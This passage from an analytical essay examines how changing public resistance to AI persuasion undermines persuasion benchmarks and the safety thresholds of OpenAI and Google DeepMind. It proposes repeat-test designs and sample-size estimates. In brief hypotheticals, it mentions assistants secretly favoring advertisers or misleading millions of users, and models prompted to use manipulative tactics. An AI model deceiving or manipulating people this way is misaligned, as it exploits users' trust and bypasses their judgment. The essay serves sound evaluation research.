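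A test of learned resistance should recruit people who are new to research studies but have experience with AI. A sample of people who have never used a chatbot would miss the learning the test is meant to detect.

Public debate can also change how people respond to a topic. In a contest between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI led by 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. The lead also shrank from 8.7 points to 3.7 as people's initial support for the policy increased, partly because supporters had less room to move. If rail fares became an election issue between two tests, people would know more about them and might already agree with the model. The model's score could then fall even if people trusted AI as much as before.

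Participants who use AI to answer survey questions are a growing concern as well. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their participants' writing through an AI detector, which flagged 92 of the 1,500 people. Suppose a chatbot that fills in a survey never changes its opinion, and real people move by 12 points. If chatbots made up 6% of the sample, the average effect would be 11.3 points. If they made up 30%, it would be 8.4 points. (Only the first of these shares is close to a real figure.)

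Refusals affect the average in the same way. In trial runs for that study, OpenAI's model refused in 5 of 10 attempts to argue for a flat tax that would cost poorer people more, so the researchers reworded the policy. In the basic income project, one model argued for its assigned side in 45 of 60 trial exchanges and the other in 53 of 60. Testers can count refusals, but they should not simply delete those conversations, because a model may refuse some kinds of people more often than others.

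### Why an old result can expire

In *Knowledge Decays* (2019), the political scientist Kevin Munger defines temporal validity as how well a finding applies to a future setting. Researchers applying a result from one city to another can measure how the cities differ, in age or income for instance, and adjust for the differences. They cannot do this for the future, which may contain something that no earlier study could have measured. Munger's example is research on government censorship done before smartphones, which could not show what would happen once most protesters carried a camera and an internet connection.

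Data from a persuasion test run in 2026 can show whether older people or frequent chatbot users are harder to persuade, so researchers can adjust the score if the population ages or uses chatbots more. But they couldn't use that data to adjust for a hypothetical 2028 scandal over assistants that secretly favored advertisers, because nobody in the 2026 sample had lived through one.

*Gnostic notes on temporal validity* (Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues, 2024) questions some of Munger's premises and argues that prior knowledge can help researchers predict what will happen in new settings. The theory of persuasion knowledge, for example, implies that a scandal about chatbots' hidden aims should lower persuasion scores more than news that a website's articles were AI-written. That prediction might be wrong, but it helps testers decide when to rerun the test.

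Munger also recommends more descriptive research, which is cheaper to keep up to date than experiments. Researchers could run a short survey every few months on whether people think chatbots try to influence them, and on whose behalf. A sudden change in the answers would be a good reason to stop relying on an old persuasion score.

### Running the same test every year

A direct test of learned resistance would use the same model, prompt and topics each year to try to persuade new participants. The testers should hold the model's files so that its developer cannot change or withdraw it. Each year, they would randomly assign participants to this frozen model, a current model, a fixed set of human-written messages, or a control conversation on an unrelated topic. They would recruit both experienced survey panel members and people new to research.

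The human-written messages show whether people have become harder to persuade in general. They also help control for the frozen model's outdated facts. A model from 2026 will still quote old rail fares in 2030, and people may find it less convincing for that reason alone. Human-written messages from 2026 will contain old fares too, so both should lose some influence. Using topics whose facts change slowly would reduce the problem further.

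The table shows how testers could interpret the results, with each effect measured against that year's control group.

| Frozen model | Human messages | Current model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady | Falls | People resist AI more, and newer models have not made up for it |
| Falls | Steady | Steady or rises | People resist the old model more, but newer models avoid or outweigh that resistance |
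| Falls | Falls | Falls | People are harder to persuade on these topics, whoever is arguing |
| Steady | Steady | Rises | Models have improved, and people have not become more resistant |
| Steady | Steady | Falls | The newer model refuses more often or argues less well |

If the frozen model's effect falls only among the experienced participants, the likely cause is their history of taking surveys. If every effect falls among both kinds of participant, the topics may have become familiar. Readers may also have begun to suspect that the human messages came from AI, so testers should ask participants at the end who they thought wrote the messages.

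The test could also show whether more people are recognizing the persuader's aim (*r* in the formula *c*(1 − *rd*)) or whether those who recognize it are discounting its arguments more (*d*). Testers could tell a random half of the frozen model's participants what the model is trying to do. If everyone in that half understands what they are told, *r* becomes 1 for them and the effect on them is *c*(1 − *d*).

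If *c* is 12, *r* is 0.2 and *d* is 0.5 (all invented values), the model moves people by 10.8 points when they are not told its aim and by 6 points when they are. If *r* later rises to 0.8 because more people suspect the aim on their own, the effects become 7.2 and 6 points. If *d* rises to 0.8 instead, because people who know the aim mind it more, the effects become 10.1 and 2.4 points. In practice the contrast would be less sharp, since only 79% of the people whom Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told about their chatbot's intent could recall it afterwards.

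### Why the lead over humans is not enough

Many studies emphasize AI's lead over human persuaders, which can hide a decline in how persuasive both are. In the contest with experts, elite debaters moved people by 8.3 points compared with a control conversation, and the AI moved them by 12.9, a lead of 4.6 points. If people later became warier of all political arguments and both effects dropped by 3 points, the debaters would move them by 5.3 points and the AI by 9.9. The lead would still be 4.6 points, although the AI would have lost nearly a quarter of its effect.

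A growing lead over campaign advertisements is just as hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues (2025) found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models in experiments with 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than the advertisements. The models may have improved, which is the obvious explanation, or people may have tired of campaign advertisements while chatbots remained as persuasive as before. Each year's test therefore needs its own control group.

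### How many people would it take?

The number of participants a test needs depends on how much opinions vary for reasons unrelated to the persuader. In the July 2026 experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, final opinions had a standard deviation of about 19.5 points among people who started from the same opinion and received the same treatment. Random variation this large can easily hide a small change in a model's effect.

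Suppose the testers want to know whether the frozen model's effect has fallen by 3 points between two years. They need four groups, or cells: a persuaded group and a control group in each year. If each cell has *n* people, the random error in its average has a variance of 19.5²/*n*. The change in the effect depends on all four averages, so their variances add up to

4 × 19.5² / *n*.

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical size of the error in the estimated change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall at the usual threshold for statistical significance, the fall has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Setting 3 points equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

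*n* = 4 × 19.5² × 2.8² / 3² ≈ 1,325.

The testers therefore need roughly 1,300 people per cell, or 5,300 altogether. Halving the fall they want to detect quadruples the number of people needed, so detecting a fall of 1.5 points would take about 5,300 people per cell. Detecting a fall of 6 points would take about 330 per cell.

Comparing the frozen model's decline with that of the human messages also takes four cells of 1,325 people, because the control group's average cancels out. The full design has 16 cells (four conditions, two years and both kinds of participant) and needs about 21,200 people. Chen and colleagues paid around $2.39 per conversation on Prolific. At that rate, recruiting everyone there would cost about $51,000.

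People who are new to research cost more to find. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters to ask for a commitment of several months, and 4,423 enrolled. A ten-minute conversation should attract more people, but those who accept may still be unusually interested in AI or politics. Testers should recruit the same way every year so that any such bias stays roughly constant.

Giving each participant several conversations would save money but reintroduce the problem the test is supposed to avoid, since people in the quiz study became harder for Claude to persuade within ten questions.

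### Why the July 2026 experiment does not answer the question

The disclosure experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr is the closest thing to a repeat test so far. They reused the prompt, the opinion questions and 60 of the policy issues from the earlier British experiments, and recruited from the same panel. Their chatbot moved people by 12.6 points when it carried no label, compared with an average of 9.4 in the earlier experiments. This might suggest that people had not become more resistant in over a year.

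However, the study was about disclosure, so it didn't need to hold everything else constant. It used a newer model, which made more factual claims. It also had no control group without a persuasive conversation, so the 12.6 points include any change that would have happened anyway.

Another problem is that the researchers deliberately picked persuadable issues, with original effects of 10.1 to 21.3 points. A score on these issues should be higher than the average across all the original issues, even if neither the model nor the audience has changed.

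Comparing the new score with the original results for the same 60 issues would create the opposite error, because some of those issues probably made the list partly by luck. Suppose the true effect on each of two issues is 11 points, but random variation produces a result of 14 for one and 8 for the other. The researchers pick the first. When they test it again, the result will probably be closer to 11, which would make it look as if people had become more resistant.

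A cleaner test could build on the British experiments, which included openly available models whose files researchers can keep and run unchanged. A team could rerun one of these models on a random sample of the original issues, with the original questions and a control group, and compare the results. A lower score would be hard to interpret, because the original experiments had no fixed human-written messages for comparison and the panel has taken many more AI studies since. But if the model still changed people's views as much as before, the public has probably not become much harder for AI to persuade.

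## What would drifting audiences do to safety thresholds?

Several AI developers have published safety frameworks that set out how capable a model can become in a dangerous area before the company has to assess it further or add safeguards. A persuasion threshold depends on what a model can do to people, so an unchanged model can cross it in either direction if people become easier or harder to persuade.

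### How OpenAI's rules on persuasion have changed

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, and that a model could produce persuasion up to its own level at almost no cost. It therefore defined most of its persuasion risk levels by the level of human persuasion a model could match.

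| Risk level | What the model can do | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Persuade as well as a low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little impact |
| Medium | Persuade as well as a typical op-ed or a conversation with an ordinary person | It would be like hiring a large, cheap, moderately skilled workforce |
| High | Persuade as well as a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
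| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | It would be a powerful weapon for controlling countries and extracting secrets |

OpenAI promised to release a model only if its risk was medium or lower after safeguards.

Drift would affect these levels differently. The first three compare AI with human persuasion, so a model's rating would stay the same if people became equally wary of both, but could drop a level if they became wary only of AI. The critical level has no human comparison, so any rise in wariness would make it harder to reach. It also requires a model to convince "almost anyone", so a model that could control one person in five would not qualify.

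The high level, persuading as well as a country-wide change agent, is too vague to test because nobody has measured how many points such an agent would move people. AI has beaten elite debaters and professional canvassers in experiments, so it is more persuasive than an ordinary person, but those results don't show whether it has reached the high level.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Under the revised version, the company closely tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks do not fit these criteria, but did not go through the criteria one by one. It added that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal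 level". In the meantime, it said, it would rely on its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and on investigations of misuse.

Drift is relevant to two of these criteria. An outdated persuasion score makes the risk harder to measure. Some of the harm may also correct itself if people learn to resist, but a voter who realizes after an election that a chatbot misled her cannot change her vote.

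Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions to the update for Fortune in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, objected that persuasion may be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that fights AI-manipulated content, thought the change was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies were giving risks less priority just as their models came closer to posing them. An anonymous AI safety researcher defended the decision, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release.

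In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepted that society needs to respond to AI persuasion but said this doesn't excuse OpenAI from tracking it. He argued that OpenAI sees the danger as "mundane and reversible", and he doubted that it would stay that way. People learning to resist AI persuasion could help keep the danger reversible, so his disagreement with OpenAI is partly about how well people will adapt.

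OpenAI has since taken up manipulation again in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets a California law on frontier AI and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as well as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. OpenAI sets capability tiers for the other three risks but not for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

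Unlike a persuasion benchmark, monitoring covers what people do with a model, but it would not reveal much about drift. OpenAI can see that an account is generating propaganda, but it usually can't see whether people who read it on another website believed it. The same number of attempts could have twice the effect on a more trusting public.

The Preparedness Framework may change again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were reaching or approaching the most serious thresholds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company was still using the framework on September 1, when it judged that its model Astra had reached the critical level for cybersecurity.

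### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI removed persuasion. Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model meets the threshold if it has "manipulative capabilities sufficient to enable it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior". It must be able to do this "in identified high stakes contexts over the course of interactions with the model", with the changes "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind labels the threshold exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

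The first two parts are about what the model can do to the people it talks to, and the third is about harm in the world. Drift affects all three. If people become warier, the model changes fewer beliefs and so causes less harm.

Google DeepMind applied the threshold to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, using 610 British participants from Prolific. Some talked to a model that was instructed to persuade them and given manipulative tactics it could use. Others read cards with arguments for or against the same position. According to the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model changed beliefs and behavior more than the cards did on most measures. It did not do significantly better than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it came nowhere near the alert threshold, an earlier warning level meant to leave a margin of safety. With only a few hundred people per model, though, the study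 could easily have missed a modest improvement over 2.5 Pro.

Akbulut and colleagues' March 2026 research was much larger, with 10,101 participants in nine studies, and covered finance and health as well as public policy. In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then talked to a model that favored one of the funds. In the health studies, they chose between two invented supplements, such as a fast sleep aid that left people groggy and a slower one that was less likely to.

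In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, a summary of the results for Google DeepMind, King (2026) reports that the model was least effective on health and that success in one area did not predict success in another. A drop in its influence over voters would therefore be weak evidence that investors had also become more resistant. King also warns that behavior in these experiments does not necessarily predict behavior outside them.

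Akbulut and colleagues report persuasion as an odds ratio, which is the odds that someone changed sides after talking to the model divided by the odds after reading the cards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of people change sides after talking to the model and 20% do after reading the cards. The odds are 0.43 and 0.25, so the ratio is 1.7. In the policy studies, the researchers presented the cards as summaries of top Google Search results. If people came to distrust search results and only 15% of card readers changed sides, the ratio would rise to 2.4, and the model would look more dangerous even though it persuaded as many people as before.

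Another of their measures would not drift in this way. They had a language model count how often Gemini used eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. The count depends on what Gemini writes, so a warier audience would affect it only by changing the conversation. But using the tactics more often did not consistently make Gemini more persuasive. Gemini 3 Pro also used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro without being measurably more effective. Counting attempts at manipulation is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether a model persuades people.

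### Could a change in the audience trigger a new assessment?

Both companies' rules for reassessing a model mostly concern changes in the model. For example, OpenAI promised in 2023 to rerun its tests whenever a model's effective computing power more than doubled. Google DeepMind tests each new frontier model before its first release, and retests a later version only if it is materially more capable in a way that could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk. A model that stayed the same while the public became more trusting would not qualify for retesting.

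Google DeepMind could take the audience into account in other ways. It considers information from outside its own tests, monitors models after release, and reviews its framework at least once a year. An employee who noticed that the public had changed could raise it at any of these points. But the rules for updating a risk assessment after release apply only to models that have already reached a threshold, so a model that passed its manipulation test has no such assessment to update.

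OpenAI's newer rules are broader. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will update its published risk report if it has good reason to think its basis for accepting the risk no longer holds. Its examples include a serious incident and a change in how people use the model, and a large change in public trust could reasonably count as well. OpenAI also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. However, it considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, so this check could miss a change in the audience.

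OpenAI does use a fixed baseline for biological and chemical weapons, comparing the help a model gives a novice with the help available from 2021 tools. Without a fixed baseline, each new model might seem to add little to the one before, even if together they had made weapons much easier to build. For AI research, OpenAI's 2025 framework compares a model's contribution with what the company's researchers could do in 2024. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI.

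None of these baselines fixes an audience for persuasion, which would be harder than fixing a set of tools. A tester can give a biology student a computer with only the tools available in 2021, but cannot make someone forget what she has learned about chatbots since then.

### How drift leads to wrong decisions

Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards for any model that moves people by 9 points or more. Its model moves people by 12 points if they do not discount its words. The table applies the formula from the first section, *c*(1 − *rd*), and all values are invented.

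| Situation | Score the developer relies on | Present effect |
|---|---|---|
| The test panel is warier than the public | 7.2 | 10.2 on the public |
| The public has become warier since the test | 10.2 | 7.2 |
| The public has become more trusting since the test | 7.2 | 9.6 |
| Four people in five are wary, and the rest are not | 7.2 | 12 on one person in five |

In the first case, 80% of the panel recognize what the model is doing and discount half its effect, but only 30% of the public do, so the developer releases the model without safeguards it should have. This could happen on Prolific, where participants may have used research chatbots before. But in the basic income project, people from Prolific changed their views more than registered voters did, so a panel could make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

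An old high score leads to the opposite mistake, where the developer keeps restrictions that are no longer necessary. The model may then refuse to help a health department write messages that persuade people to quit smoking. This is harmful, but usually less so than leaving out a safeguard that people need.

The third case, in which people might become less resistant, gets less attention because most worries about decay assume the opposite. In the month-long study of misinformation, people agreed with an accurate chatbot somewhat more often by the end. In the example, the public recognizes the persuasion as often as before, but the discount falls from 50% to 25%. A model that passed its test is now over the threshold, and its developer has no new version to prompt another test.

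The fourth case can occur even if the test is new and the panel represents the public perfectly. Eighty percent of people move by 6 points and 20% by 12, so the average is

0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 12 = 7.2.

If the wary share later rises to 95%, the average falls to 6.3 points. The model looks safer, but the remaining 5% still move by 12 points. A persuader who can find those people will mainly target them, much as an absurd scam letter may select the most credulous readers.

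A study of the size that Google DeepMind used for Gemini 3 Pro would struggle to detect such a group. One fifth of its 610 participants is about 122 people, of whom 84 would have talked to the model and 38 would have read the cards. If the study had measured opinions in points, with a standard deviation of 19.5 as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the standard error for this group would have been

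19.5 × √(1/84 + 1/38) ≈ 3.8 points.

An estimate of 12 points would then have a 95% interval from about 4.5 to 19.5, so the tester could not tell whether these people were twice as easy to persuade as everyone else or no different.

### Fixing the audience

Testers cannot preserve an audience, but they could estimate how a new model would have affected an earlier one. To do this, they would run the new model alongside a frozen persuader from an earlier test. If resistance reduces both models' effects by the same share, then

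new model's effect on the original audience = its present effect × (frozen persuader's original effect / frozen persuader's present effect).

Suppose the frozen persuader moved people by 10 points in the first year and moves them by 8 now, while the new model moves them by 12. The new model would have moved the original audience by 15 points.

The 15-point estimate is probably too high if the new model avoids a style that people have learned to distrust. People would then have little resistance to the model, and it might have moved the original audience by only slightly more than 12 points. The true figure is probably between 12 and 15. That range is precise enough for a developer with a threshold of 16, but not for one with a threshold of 13.

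A more basic weakness of a fixed audience is that it goes out of date. By 2035, an estimate of how persuasive a model is to the public of 2026 may have little connection with any harm the model could do. The estimate would be just as misleading if people had become more trusting, because it would understate the danger. Developers would also need a score from a current audience.

### Expiry dates and limits for vulnerable groups

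A developer could instead treat every persuasion score as valid for a limited time, perhaps a year. Retesting with 2,650 participants would cost only about $6,300, at the $2.39 per conversation that researchers paid on Prolific. If half of them talked to the model and half had a conversation about something else, the developer could estimate the model's effect to within about 1.5 points.

A year might still be too long, since employers on Freelancer.com began to discount tailored letters within a month. An expiry date would work better with a rule that ends a score's validity early after certain events, such as a scandal or a sharp change in surveys of public trust.

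The developer also needs a rule for what happens when a score expires. Google DeepMind already applies safeguards when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, and a developer could do the same when a model's expired score was close to the threshold. This would not help if the company had already published the model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, because it could not withdraw people's copies if a new test later showed that the public had become easier to persuade.

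A developer could also limit the persuasive effect allowed in any vulnerable group, since an average can hide larger effects in some groups even with a fixed audience or an expiry date. This would answer part of Radsch's objection, but the developer would have to know which groups to test. Research offers little guidance so far, because studies disagree about whether frequent AI users are harder to persuade, and the evidence about age is weak.

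Testing many small groups would cause false alarms. Suppose a developer tests ten groups of 122 people, and the model's true effect is 7.2 points in every group. If each estimate has a standard error of 3.8 points, the highest of the ten would typically be about 13 by chance. To avoid this, the developer would have to choose a few groups in advance and recruit several hundred people from each.

Some of the most vulnerable people are also the hardest to study ethically, because a researcher should not try to manipulate a child or someone in a mental health crisis to test how well manipulation works. King writes that Google DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to study people's deeply held personal beliefs, where they might be more susceptible. For groups that nobody can safely test, a developer would have to assume that the model affects them more than the general public, or keep the model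 away from them.

### Can public resistance count as a safeguard?

Google DeepMind already gives some weight to the public's ability to defend itself. Its framework recommends how well companies should protect a model's weights from theft once the model reaches each threshold. For harmful manipulation, Google DeepMind argues against security measures that would seriously slow innovation, because manipulation does its harm more slowly and because of "the viability of social defenses against large-scale misuse". It makes a similar argument about cyberattacks, expecting society to adapt if someone steals a model.

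OpenAI does not specify what the social defenses against manipulation are or how strong they would have to be. It holds its own safeguards to a stricter standard. It identifies how a severe harm could occur, chooses a way to measure whether each safeguard would prevent that harm, and decides how effective the safeguard has to be.

Public resistance would have trouble meeting that standard. In the best result so far, disclosing a campaign chatbot's intent and instructions roughly halved its effect, but a dishonest campaign would not disclose them. Warnings about sycophantic chatbots did much less. There is no evidence that resistance learned from one model protects people against a later one with a different style.

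A developer can't repair public resistance the way it can repair a filter. If people become more trusting, the developer can warn them, but they may not listen.

Counting resistance as a safeguard could also reward bad behavior. Suppose one company's assistant turns out to have misled millions of users, and the public begins to distrust all chatbots. Persuasion scores would fall for every company, including the one that caused the distrust, which could then release a more persuasive model with fewer safeguards.

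### Should thresholds track harm or capability?

The argument for tracking present harm is that thresholds exist to prevent people from getting hurt. Safeguards cost money and can block useful work, and a developer that restricts a model because it would have persuaded the public of 2026 may be protecting people who no longer need protection. Persuasion also requires an audience, so even a measure of pure capability would have to refer to some group of people. EU law mostly takes the harm-based view. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

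Google DeepMind has moved in this direction. Its Gemini 3 Pro report says its revised methods assess expected real-world harm more directly, instead of focusing mainly on capability. This can change whether a model reaches a threshold. Under the earlier rules, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it under the new rules, although it did better on one set of biology tests. Google DeepMind kept its safeguards in place as a precaution, but a company under more commercial pressure might not.

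The main argument for tracking capability is that a developer must choose safeguards before releasing a model, when nobody has yet seen the harm. The developer cannot know whether the public will be as wary in two years, or whether someone will prompt the model to write in a style that people trust. Akbulut and colleagues argue similarly about manipulation that, before release, developers can reliably observe only how the model behaves. They also argue that manipulation wrongs people even if it fails, because it is an attempt to bypass their judgment.

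Developers already make worst-case assumptions about the model. When OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities, it uses a version that almost never refuses and gives it the best tools available, because a determined attacker would do the same. A determined manipulator would also choose the most susceptible audience, so it is inconsistent to test the strongest version of a model on whoever signs up for a survey.

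Companies have more reason to measure a model's capability when deciding whether it needs safeguards at all, and more reason to measure present harm when deciding how strict those safeguards should be. The frameworks already separate these decisions. Google DeepMind first assesses a model's risk without safeguards, then the risk that remains with them. OpenAI likewise writes separate reports on a model's capabilities and its safeguards. Public resistance belongs in the second assessment, where the company would have to show that it exists, protects the people most at risk, and is likely to last.

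Audience resistance currently affects the first assessment, though no one decided that it should. A test on today's participants measures *c*(1 − *rd*), the effect that remains after their existing resistance. In the invented example, the model scores 7.2 points, below the 9-point threshold, so the company never reaches the second assessment. If the first assessment used *c* instead, the model would score 12 and need safeguards. The company could then argue for lighter safeguards by showing that most people discount the model's words, but it would also have to explain how it would protect the one person in five who does not.

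Nobody can observe *c* directly, because even people who do not suspect a particular chatbot may have grown warier of persuasion in general. A tester could estimate *c* from the effect on participants who noticed nothing suspicious. Those people may be unusually easy to persuade, which would make the estimate too high, but for a first assessment an overestimate is safer than an underestimate.
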